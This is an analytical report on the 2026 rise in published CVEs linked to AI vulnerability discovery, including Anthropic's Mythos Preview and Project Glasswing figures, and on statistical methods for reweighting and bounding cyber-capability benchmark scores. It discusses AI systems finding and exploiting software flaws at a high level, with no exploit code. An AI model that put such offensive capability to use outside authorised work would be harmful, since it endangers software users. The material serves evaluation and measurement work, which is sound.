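Epoch AI counts 3,009 CVEs published in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

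| Month | CVEs published | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 3,983 | 41% |
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 41% |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 49% |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 45% |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 48% |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 56% |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 52% |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 46% |

Compared with an average month in 2025, the rise is 4.3-fold, far larger than any earlier rise in the data. Compared with November 2025 it is 5.7-fold, but that month had the lowest count of the year. The share of flaws rated high or critical is slightly above its 2025 level, so minor flaws do not explain the rise.

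Epoch AI warns that the dates show when a CVE was published, not when the flaw was found. Partners were also using Mythos Preview before the announcement, which may have raised the March figure. Reporting practice varies a lot between organisations. The Linux kernel, for example, has a policy of giving CVEs to thousands of bug fixes.

A large batch of patches can also make a single month look exceptional. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update. The measured rise also depends on the source. From January to August, disclosures roughly doubled by Google's count, Greig reports, but nearly tripled by Epoch AI's.

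The timing of the rise does not identify its cause. The total fell slightly in April and rose fastest from July onwards. This fits an AI model having found many flaws in spring, because finders commonly give a vendor 90 days before they publish. But by July, more organisations had also started searching, with several new models.

### Project Glasswing's results

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's early-access programme for partners. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Most of the flaws were not yet public, so outsiders could not check the total.

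Anthropic published more detail about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but much less reliable about its severity. The company did not explain who had rated the partners' flaws, so a careful review might lower the headline figure.

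Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source findings. It includes results from other Claude models too.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| CVEs and GitHub advisories | 88 | 733 |

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* also gives the May figures for reports and advisories. Between the two dates, candidates rose by 65% while identifiers rose roughly eightfold. Much of the growth in identifiers came from people working through a backlog, so someone who tracked only identifiers would overestimate how much more productive the models had become. The comparison is approximate because the November figure counts a flaw twice if it has both a CVE and a GitHub advisory.

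By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2%. That rate doesn't necessarily apply to the other 31,590, because the firms review the most serious candidates first. The confirmed candidates also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, and some of those may be false.

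According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the November totals, including the number of reports, were lower than October's because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. A total that can fall after a recount is a poor basis for comparing two developers with similar CVE counts.

### Ability or spending

Epoch AI examined the claims about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). To measure exploit writing, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Scores were close to the maximum on every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it used CVE counts instead.

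It counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits. If organisations suddenly spend far more on searching, they will find more flaws even with an older model.

The analysis offers two pieces of evidence that older models were already good at this. One comes from the start-up AISLE, which said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. AISLE's claim is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

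The other evidence comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one held up as a vulnerability, according to Garrity. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding flaws than earlier tools. However, curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners and fixed many of the flaws those tools found, which left fewer for Mythos Preview to find. A fair comparison would run the old and new tools on the same version of curl, from before those fixes.

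Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Both save reviewers' time, so they could increase the number of confirmed flaws per dollar even if the model produced no more candidate flaws.

Later evidence supports parts of both readings. Epoch AI (2026) found that the same 21 organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a highest monthly total of about 490 before the announcement. Epoch AI wrote that some of the increase was "almost certainly due to increased feasibility of discovery", though more interest in searching may also have contributed.

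Search effort grew. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so partners, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The fourfold rise in reports on GitHub came before the announcement, and Cyber Daily reports that the number of people reporting more than doubled over the same period. Reports per person therefore less than doubled, and the rest of the increase came from new reporters.

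Older systems could also find flaws in heavily audited code. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's report that its system found all twelve new flaws in OpenSSL's January 2026 release. AISLE was also credited with finding 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. These earlier finds make it harder to attribute the whole surge to one model released in April.

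Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* disputes how widespread the surge was. It examined the 100 busiest CNAs around mid-2026 and found that only 24 had measurably sped up over the previous 18 months. Growth in the overall total had already accelerated in October 2022. The article also criticises analyses that pick a few CNAs and add up their counts. Monthly CVEs have more than doubled since June, so more CNAs may have sped up by now. Those that have not may also have flaws waiting for staff to process them, so a flat count is weak evidence that AI has found little in their software.

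Flaws publicly credited to AI account for little of the rise in CVEs. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Epoch AI's monthly counts total about 11,300 more CVEs for that half-year than for the first half of 2025, so the attributed flaws account for at most about 9% of the increase. AI's true share is probably much higher, because many records don't name the tool. When VulnCheck searched for Anthropic's CVEs after the Glasswing announcement, 75 records mentioned the company, 40 credited its researchers and one named Glasswing.

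The same VulnCheck report found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. This early evidence suggests that a large count of AI-found flaws doesn't mean those flaws are unusually dangerous.

Ability and spending probably both contributed to the surge, and they are hard to separate because people spend more on a search when each dollar finds more flaws. The surge is good evidence that AI-assisted searches now find many serious flaws, but it shows little about how much better one model is than the model before it.

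### When AI companies assign CVEs

The share of reported flaws that get a CVE is changing too. OpenAI was already a CNA for flaws in its own products, under a policy that OpenAI (2025) published in November 2025. The temporary CNA status that it and Anthropic now have extends to some other organisations' software. The rules are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for six months before a formal review:

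- People must validate the findings, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce.
- The company may not assign a CVE if the product's supplier is itself a CNA.
- It must tell any other supplier that the supplier can choose a different CNA. It can publish a CVE itself if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours.
- It must check for duplicates.
- Any flaw that it discloses publicly and that meets the programme's criteria should get a CVE, however minor.
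- It should not assign a CVE if the flaw matters only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

These rules could greatly raise a company's count. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and its 5,087 reports had led to only 230 CVEs by November. If half of the reports got a CVE, the count would be over 2,500, or eleven times as high, with no change in the models. One finding can also produce several CVEs. At least four findings on the dashboard have two each, including one in the FreeBSD operating system.

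Other rules and habits lower the count. Mozilla assigns the CVEs for Firefox, so a count of only the CVEs that Anthropic assigned would miss the 271 flaws Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Flaws that a supplier finds in unreleased code normally get no CVE. Two finders may also discover the same flaw. Garrity describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

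The CNA's name does not reliably show who found a flaw. For example, according to Cybersecurity Dive, GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVEs in 2026 by August, which GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed was the most by any CNA in a year. Those flaws came from many people and projects, and the total mostly reflects how many reports GitHub received and processed.

Ficorilli also said that inaccurate AI-generated reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year, but that newer models produce mostly valid ones. This shift can raise CVE counts quickly even if the number of reports stays the same. If 100 of every 1,000 reports used to describe real flaws and 700 now do, the number of potential CVEs rises sevenfold.

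But the remaining false reports are harder to spot. Ficorilli described maintainers who decide that a report "looks valid enough" and simply fix the supposed flaw. A patch is therefore weaker evidence of a real flaw than it used to be, although Anthropic is probably right that it is a more reliable sign of impact than a security firm's verdict. A CVE doesn't guarantee that a flaw is real either. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the invented SQLite flaws reached the NVD.

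At a July forum on AI-found flaws held by the CVE Program (2026), most people who commented on report quality described more duplicates and false alarms, while some had noticed better evidence and clearer writing. Developers whose reports go to overworked maintainers may wait longer for CVEs than equally capable developers whose reports go to well-staffed companies.

### What a report of AI-found flaws should disclose

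A developer who cites a count as evidence of a model's ability should publish enough for readers to work out the yield:

- Projects searched: the names, versions and amount of code, including projects where the system found nothing. Otherwise, the developer could search 100 projects and report only the ten most productive.
- Effort: the money spent on the model, the hours staff spent on the harness and on review, and the dates of the search. Credits that the developer gave away should count at their normal price.
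- All findings: the number of candidates, false alarms, duplicates and findings that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic's dashboard is unusually good on this point. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so readers can later check that nobody has changed the details.
- Confirmed share: who checked the findings, how they chose which ones to check, and what they counted as a real flaw. A random sample of the unchecked findings would show whether the published rate applies to them.
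- Severity: ratings from people who haven't seen the model's own rating and don't know which system found the flaw. A speaker at the CVE Program's forum said that models can overstate severity when asked for a score, and do better when they answer the individual CVSS questions.
- An older model's results: the same search with the same code, harness, budget and reviewers.

An older model's results are the most useful information for judging progress, but developers rarely supply them. Anthropic gives a partial comparison, reporting that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the two searches covered different versions, and Anthropic does not say how much effort went into each. If Opus 4.6 had found 200 of Mythos Preview's 271 flaws in the same version and on the same budget, most of that count would have reflected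 the decision to search rather than the newer model's greater ability.

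## Reweighting a score to a chosen population

If a test contains too many memory errors for its purpose, the builder can keep every task and change how much each one counts. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey. The builder splits the flaws into groups, or strata, measures the model's solve rate in each, and weights each rate by that stratum's share of the target population.

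Take a test with 100 tasks and a target in which 30% of flaws are memory errors, 40% are injection flaws and 30% are access-control flaws:

| | Memory errors | Injection flaws | Access-control flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Solved | 68 (85%) | 9 (60%) | 1 (20%) | 78 (78%) |
| Share of the target | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Contribution to the new score | 25.5 points | 24 points | 6 points | 55.5% |

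Reweighting lowers the score from 78% to 55.5%. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work is choosing the strata and finding their shares.

### Choosing strata and finding their shares

Strata are useful for reweighting when the model's success rate differs between them and their shares of the target population can be estimated. Flaw type often meets both conditions. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test of code review in JavaScript, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection and command injection flaws, half of the path traversal flaws and none of the forged-request flaws. The security company Snyk used its own scanner's findings as the answer key, so these rates measure agreement with that scanner.

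Some good predictors fail the second condition. In *CyberGym*'s original tests, the length of the triggering input predicted success better than the type of memory error did. But nobody knows how long the triggering inputs of undiscovered flaws are, so a builder can't weight by length for a target population that includes those flaws.

Each stratum also needs enough tasks to give a reliable solve rate. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 250 repair tasks covering 185 CWE types. A separate stratum for each type would have held only one or two tasks, so the paper's ten classes are a better choice. Even so, the smallest class has 17 tasks, and a solve rate near 60% in that class would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

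An organisation can estimate the target shares for its own code by classifying a random sample of flaws from its bug tracker. The sample doesn't have to be large. If the 30/40/30 split above came from a sample of 100 flaws, the uncertainty in the shares would raise the standard error of the final score from 7.5 points to only 7.9.

The KEV catalogue gives rough shares for flaws that attackers exploit. For a builder who cares about future attacks, it would be risky to base weights on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each CVE soon, because those weights would be too low for many flaws that attackers go on to use. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), only 8.3% of the CVEs in the KEV catalogue had an EPSS score above 0.9 at any time before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score before their exploitation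 became known. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) adds that EPSS favours CVEs that defenders commonly detect in attacks.

### Weights and precision

A task's weight is its stratum's share of the target population divided by that stratum's share of the test. Each memory error counts as 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 of a task, each injection flaw as 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67 tasks, and each access-control flaw as 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 tasks.

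The weight of 6 makes the reweighted score sensitive to the result of a single task. If the model had solved one more access-control task, the raw score would have risen by one point and the reweighted score by six.

Two formulas describe the loss of precision. Here w is a task's weight, W is a stratum's share of the target, p is its solve rate and n is its number of tasks:

```
effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)
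                      = 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 15 × 2.67² + 5 × 6²)
                      = 10,000 / 298 ≈ 34

standard error = √( sum over strata of W² × p × (1 − p) / n )
               = √( 0.00014 + 0.00256 + 0.00288 ) ≈ 0.075
```

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision. Here it is roughly 34, although the test has 100 tasks. The standard error is 7.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the raw score, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 70%. The test is precise enough to show that 78% is too high for the chosen target, but not to distinguish a model that solves half of the target's flaws from one that solves two thirds.

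Even that interval is too narrow, because the standard-error formula is unreliable for a stratum with five tasks. One success in five is compatible with a true solve rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. With the other two solve rates held fixed, that range alone would put the score between 50% and 71%.

New tasks would help most in access control, where the five existing tasks contribute just over half of the variance. The 80 memory-error tasks contribute less than 3%. Adding 20 access-control tasks would reduce the standard error from 7.5 points to 5.7 if the model solved them at the same rate, while adding 80 memory-error tasks would reduce it only to 7.4. A new test of 100 tasks with the same mix as the target population would have a standard error of about 4.3 points.

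Merging the two small strata brings back some of the original bias. The merged stratum would have 20 tasks and a solve rate of 50%, which gives a score of 60.5%. This is five points higher than with the strata kept separate, because the merged stratum has three injection flaws for every access-control flaw, while the target has four for every three.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Another approach gives each task a weight of one divided by the chance that a flaw like it got into the test. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The hypothetical population of 10,000 flaws described earlier contributed 9% of its memory errors and 1% of its access-control errors to a test. Each memory error in the test therefore represents about 11 flaws and each access-control error represents 100:

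```
(360 × 11.1 + 15 × 100) / (450 × 11.1 + 50 × 100) = 5,500 / 10,000 = 55%
```

This recovers the true rate from a raw score of 75%.

The method works best if the researchers chose the inclusion rates themselves. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in 31,132 add-ons for AI agents, called skills. Only 11.5% of them came with scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of the sample they studied closely, so they would see enough flaws in code. They gave each skill with scripts a weight of 0.115 / 0.40 = 0.29 and each skill without scripts a weight of 1.48.

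For public records, builders have to estimate the chance that each vulnerability was recorded. Ding and Le Goues found CVEs for 9% of the out-of-bounds writes that OSS-Fuzz had reported and 1% of the out-of-bounds reads. To represent all of those reports, a test built from the 56 CVEs would need to weight each write by about 11 and each read by about 99, which would give it an effective sample size of about 25.

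If several features affect whether a flaw enters the test, such as its type, programming language and severity, a builder can fit a statistical model that uses them to predict each flaw's chance of inclusion. Fitting the model requires data on flaws that were left out. A builder who starts from CVE records can see which ones never became tasks, so the method can correct for losses between the record and the test. It can't correct in the same way for flaws that never got a record, because nobody has a list of them.

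Very small chances of inclusion also make the score unstable. A flaw with a 0.1% chance gets a weight of 1,000 and could decide the result alone. Builders often cap such weights, which makes the score more stable but leaves some of the bias in place.

### Raking to separate totals

Sometimes a builder knows the target population's shares by flaw type and by language, but not the share for each combination of the two. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of shares, then the other, and repeats until both match.

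Suppose a different test has 100 tasks. In the target population, 30% of flaws are memory errors, and 40% of flaws are in C or C++.

| | Tasks | Solved | Share after raking | Weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in C or C++ | 60 | 51 (85%) | 24.6% | 0.41 |
| Memory errors in other languages | 5 | 4 (80%) | 5.4% | 1.09 |
| Other flaws in C or C++ | 15 | 9 (60%) | 15.4% | 1.03 |
| Other flaws in other languages | 20 | 7 (35%) | 54.6% | 2.73 |

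The first adjustment brings memory errors to the correct 30%, but C and C++ still make up 58%. Correcting the language shares then lowers memory errors to 22%. After about five rounds, both shares are within 0.1 percentage points of their correct values, and the score has fallen from 71% to about 54%.

Raking preserves the test's pattern of which types go with which languages, and that pattern may be wrong for the target. The builder can check how much this matters by finding the lowest and highest scores possible under any mix of types and languages that matches both sets of totals. Here the score ranges only from 52.5% to 58.5%, so the raked score is a reasonable summary. If the range were wider, the builder would have reason to collect data on how types and languages combine in the target.

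### Are the recorded flaws typical of their stratum?

All three methods rest on the assumption that, within a stratum, the flaws in the test are as hard for the model as those left out. There is good reason to doubt this, because three selection effects each probably make the tested flaws easier than the rest. Fuzzers reach shallow memory errors first, flaws with a proof of concept seem more likely to get a CVE, and test builders discard many flaws because they can't reproduce them.

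The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In *ExploitGym*, models did worse on V8 flaws found by fuzzing than on those reported by people.

The error can be large. Suppose only one in five of the target's flaws has a record, and the model solves unrecorded flaws half as often as recorded ones in every stratum. The reweighted score would still be 55.5%, but the true rate would be 33%.

A builder can look for signs of the problem by comparing flaws within a stratum. If the data include the date each flaw entered the code, the builder can separate the flaws that fuzzers found within days from those that survived years of fuzzing. The longer-lived flaws are probably a better guide to the flaws that remain undiscovered. If the model does much worse on them, the score for the whole stratum is probably too high.

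### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum that has no tasks. If the example test had no access-control flaws, the other two strata would contribute 49.5 points, and the true score could be anywhere from 49.5% to 79.5%. Rescaling the remaining shares, as many builders would, gives 71%, but that score describes a population without access-control flaws.

Wrong type labels distort the score more after weighting. Suppose the only access-control flaw the model solved was really an injection flaw. Correcting that label would change the solve rates to 0 of 4 for access control and 10 of 16 for injection, and the score would drop from 55.5% to 50.5%. A builder should therefore check every label in the strata with the largest weights, even if checking a sample is enough elsewhere. For tasks with no type, the bounds described earlier apply.

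The standard error also does not account for errors in the target shares. For a target that nobody has measured, such as all flaws in deployed software, the shares are guesses. If access-control flaws made up 20% of the target and injection flaws 50%, the score would be 59.5%. With shares of 40% and 30%, it would be 51.5%. It is better to publish that range than a single score given to one decimal place.

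### Estimating the number of unrecorded flaws

If two teams search the same software independently, the overlap between their results helps estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes the simplest version. If the first search finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

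Such estimates could supply the missing target shares. Suppose two searches each find 100 memory errors, with 50 in common, and 20 access-control flaws, with 2 in common. The estimated total is 200 flaws of each type. Together the searches found 150 distinct memory errors and 38 distinct access-control flaws, so memory errors make up 80% of the findings, compared with 50% of the estimated total. The estimate for access control is very imprecise, however. With three shared flaws instead of two, it would fall from 200 to 133.

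The method's main weakness is that it treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 200 easy flaws and 800 hard ones, and each search finds half of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Each search finds 140 flaws, and the two searches have about 52 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 140 × 140 / 52, or about 377, although the program has 1,000 flaws. Estimating the easy and hard flaws separately would give the right answer, but nobody can sort undiscovered flaws in advance.

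Real searches have this problem. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscovered some types of flaw in Chromium and Firefox significantly more often than others, and severe flaws more often than minor ones. AI searches also concentrate on the same kinds of flaw. Mosk quotes Anthropic's researchers, who looked for memory corruption flaws "because they can be validated with relative ease". Lbath and colleagues say that in October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

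*CyberGym*'s results show how far off an estimate can be. *CyberGym* ran two models on 431 open-source projects to look for new flaws. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. The formula gives a total of about 39, only 14 more than the 25 already found. A year later, outside reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 of the findings from Anthropic's scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. Those scans covered more code and more kinds of flaw, but that is unlikely to explain a count more than 100 times the estimate.

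The estimate can also be far too high if maintainers fix the first team's flaws before the second team starts, because the overlap then almost disappears. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes security researcher Dan Geer's proposal to avoid this by having two teams search the same code in turn, with no fixes in between. Using different models for the two searches may also help. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested whether models could rediscover flaws that AI had found before, reports that the flaws different models miss only partly overlap.

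With three or more searches, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but any estimate of the number of flaws that every search missed still depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a useful total to estimate, because he sees no reason to think the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. Capture-recapture is most useful for a fixed version of one program, where a builder can treat the result as a rough minimum if the main problem is that some flaws are harder to find than others.

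### Tasks from the same project

The standard errors so far treat every task as independent evidence. But tasks from one project often share a file format, a coding style and a build system. If a model learns to construct valid Songjar files for one task, the next Songjar task will be easier. Ten tasks from one project therefore provide less information about the model than ten tasks from ten projects.

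The loss depends on how many tasks share a project and on how similar their results are. Statisticians measure the similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if tasks from one project are no more alike than any others and 1 if the model always solves all of them or none:

```
variance multiplier = 1 + (average number of other tasks in the same project) × ρ
```

By *CyberGym*'s list of projects, the average task shares its project with about 31 others. This average is taken over tasks, so large projects count heavily. If ρ, the correlation between results on tasks from the same project, were 0.1, the variance of the score would be about four times what it would be if the tasks were unrelated. The 1,507 tasks would then give only as much precision as about 360 unrelated ones, and the standard error of Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1% score would be 2.0 points instead of 1.0. ρ could be lower,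 since *CyberGym* notes that large projects such as GNU Binutils contain many separate programs with different code.

In the example test, suppose the memory errors come from eight projects with ten tasks each, the injection flaws from five projects with three each, and the access-control flaws all from one project. With ρ at 0.2, the standard error of the reweighted score rises from 7.5 points to 9.6, and the 95% interval widens to about 37–74%. The single access-control project is a particular worry because the model's performance on access-control flaws in other projects can't be estimated from the data.

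Builders with enough projects don't have to guess ρ. They can draw whole projects at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the standard error. They can also calculate a clustered standard error, using the method that Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes for language-model tests. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does this calculation. Miller found that clustered standard errors can be over three times as large as the usual ones on tests with related groups of questions, such as reading-comprehension questions that share a passage. Security tasks can be related in a similar way when they share a project.

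### Reweighting in practice

To check whether a few large projects had determined its results, *CyberGym* averaged the success rate within each project and then across all 188, so that each project counted equally. It did the same for the 28 crash types. Neither change significantly affected its conclusions about the models and agents, which is some reassurance that GNU Binutils and Ghostscript had not determined the ranking.

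This check is narrow. Giving every project equal weight makes the single nginx task count as much as all 103 Binutils tasks together, a mix no user is likely to choose. It also reduces the effective sample size from 1,507 to about 420, and weighting crash types equally reduces it to about 180. The tests used 2025 models, which solved at most about a fifth of the tasks. Most importantly, nearly every task involves a memory error, so no weighting can show how a model would do on permission checks.

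Weights can also reflect how much each flaw matters. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 12 Windows components and estimated the bug bounty each discovery would earn. Grok 4.7 found more flaws than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (25 to 19), but DeepSeek's were worth more ($68,000 to $57,500). An AI judge determined each flaw's impact and matched the supplier's label in 95% of queries. With so few flaws, a few with high bounties could have reversed the order by chance.

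Weighting tasks by monetary value can reduce precision even more than weighting them by flaw type. The 40 bounties in *BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) range from $10 to $30,485, so weighting by bounty would make the most valuable task count about 3,000 times as much as a $10 task.

### Showing several targets at once

Since users care about different flaws, a builder should publish the number of tasks and number solved in each stratum, along with scores for a few targets chosen in advance. The table does this for the example model (A) and a second model (B), which solves 56 of the 80 memory errors, 11 of the 15 injection flaws and 3 of the 5 access-control flaws. The two middle rows use rounded shares from the MITRE data discussed earlier, rescaled to cover only these three groups. Standard errors are in brackets and ignore clustering by project.

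| Target | Memory / injection / access control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test's own mix | 80 / 15 / 5 | 78% (3.8) | 70% (4.6) |
| Recorded CVEs | 19 / 57 / 25 | 55% (8.5) | 69% (8.5) |
| Exploited flaws (KEV) | 43 / 34 / 23 | 62% (6.2) | 69% (6.7) |
| The 30/40/30 target | 30 / 40 / 30 | 55.5% (7.5) | 68% (8.1) |

Model A scores higher than Model B on the test's own mix and lower on the other three mixes. Model B's score hardly changes because it does about equally well on all three types. A buyer who saw only the raw scores would probably choose Model A.

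The evidence for B is still weak. B leads by 13 points on the 30/40/30 target, but treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 11 points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the builder should calculate the difference task by task, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also recommend reporting results for each class of flaw instead of one number. On *CWE-bench*, the top four agents were within three points of each other overall, but each led or tied for the lead in at least one of the ten classes. The researchers released 4,400 agent runs on the benchmark's 100 public tasks, so readers can apply their own weights. However, some classes have very few public tasks, such as input validation, which has only four.

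A table of targets should also show how much of each target the test leaves out. The three groups in the example cover about half of both the recorded CVEs and the exploited flaws. If model A's ability on the remaining types is unknown, its success rate could be anywhere from 29% to 76% on all recorded CVEs, and from 31% to 81% on all exploited flaws. Only new tasks of the missing types can narrow those ranges.

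## Adding flaws that the public records lack

Tasks of the missing types can come from several sources. Each source fills a different gap and has its own bias.

| Source | How the builder makes a task | Gap it can fill | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation's private flaws | Restore the code from just before an internal fix | In-house code, permission flaws | One company's code and testing habits |
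| Researchers' unpublished flaws | Set the task before an advisory or fix is public | Flaws with no published solution | The researchers' own expertise |
| Planted flaws | Insert a flaw into real code and write an exploit for it | Any type that an exploit can confirm | The builder's choices, and traces of the edit |
| AI-found flaws | Restore the code from before the fix | Flaws that survived years of review and fuzzing | Nothing that AI can't find |
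| Other public databases | Start from an advisory that may have no CVE | Web software, regional products | Reporting habits, and software that is easy to rebuild |
| Fresh flaws | Use flaws that became public after the model's training | Flaws that the model can't remember | Whatever people happened to report recently |

### One company's private flaws

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built a test from flaws in Airbnb's code. They used tickets from the company's bug bounty programme, penetration tests by outside security firms, and reports by its own engineers. They dropped tickets that had no link to a fix or whose fix didn't change application code.

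A real flaw should be in the code just before its fix and gone just after. The researchers had a language model compare the ticket with both versions, and kept the flaw only if the model found it in the old version but not in the new one. This left 49 tasks, in which an agent searches the old code. The check guards against some of the errors in patch-derived labels and against incomplete fixes like those in *CyberGym*. But it may also remove flaws that a model can't recognise even with the ticket, which would make the test easier.

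In a second set of 40 tasks, the agent reviews the code change that introduced the flaw, as if developers had not yet accepted it. The researchers used a model to identify the change that likely introduced each flaw, and one of them confirmed it by hand. They left out flaws that arose from several changes together.

The agents could read files and search for file names, but could not run code. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on an agent's findings would have largely fixed the known flaw. The table shows the share of flaws found, with 95% confidence intervals.

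| Model | Reviewing a change (40 tasks) | Searching the code (49 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

GPT-5.5 came first at reviewing changes and Sonnet 4.6 at searching code, but only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in reviewing changes remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also had a model revise the agents' instructions once, using the flaws the agents had missed. No result changed by more than four tasks.

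These results come from single runs, and GPT-5.5 judged its own findings as well as other models'. Nobody has checked the judge against human experts on a large scale. The test also doesn't measure false alarms. In nine code searches where Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, it reported an average of five other problems per search, some of which may be real.

After filtering, authorisation flaws heavily outnumbered other types. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute this to the kinds of flaw their three sources tend to find. They split the flaws into authorisation flaws and all others and sampled from both groups, a choice they describe as partly subjective. They don't report each group's size or the models' results on each group, so readers can't reweight the scores.

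A surplus of authorisation flaws is still useful to an evaluation builder whose other tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, which has almost none. Private flaws can also test knowledge that public code rarely requires. For example, all three models consistently missed cases where a program revealed a field that only Airbnb's staff would know was confidential.

### Unpublished flaws

Heldt and colleagues tested seven agent systems in five nonpublic software environments. Four involve flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately and the suppliers had not yet patched. The fifth is a protocol variant they constructed. Each system tried to exploit the flaws and, separately, to repair them, and could earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

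Average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across the five environments, and average repair scores ranged from 0 to 0.50. Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments and lower in the other two. On the 209 public memory errors in the same study, three systems succeeded at 77–96% of attacks.

The comparison can't show whether exposure to public flaws in training caused this gap. Heldt and colleagues point out that the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, in the systems tested and in scoring, since the public tasks were pass or fail. Relevant material could also have been in the training data even where no solution had been published.

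The study is more useful as an example of how to make such tasks than as a source of tasks for a stratum. The researchers chose software they knew well, and five environments are too few to represent any type of flaw. They also withheld the flaw types to protect the unpatched software, so readers can't tell which stratum each result belongs to.

After a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). Some of these intervals covered unfinished repairs, but a repair-task checker that replays only the original exploit will probably still accept some bad patches.

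### Planted flaws

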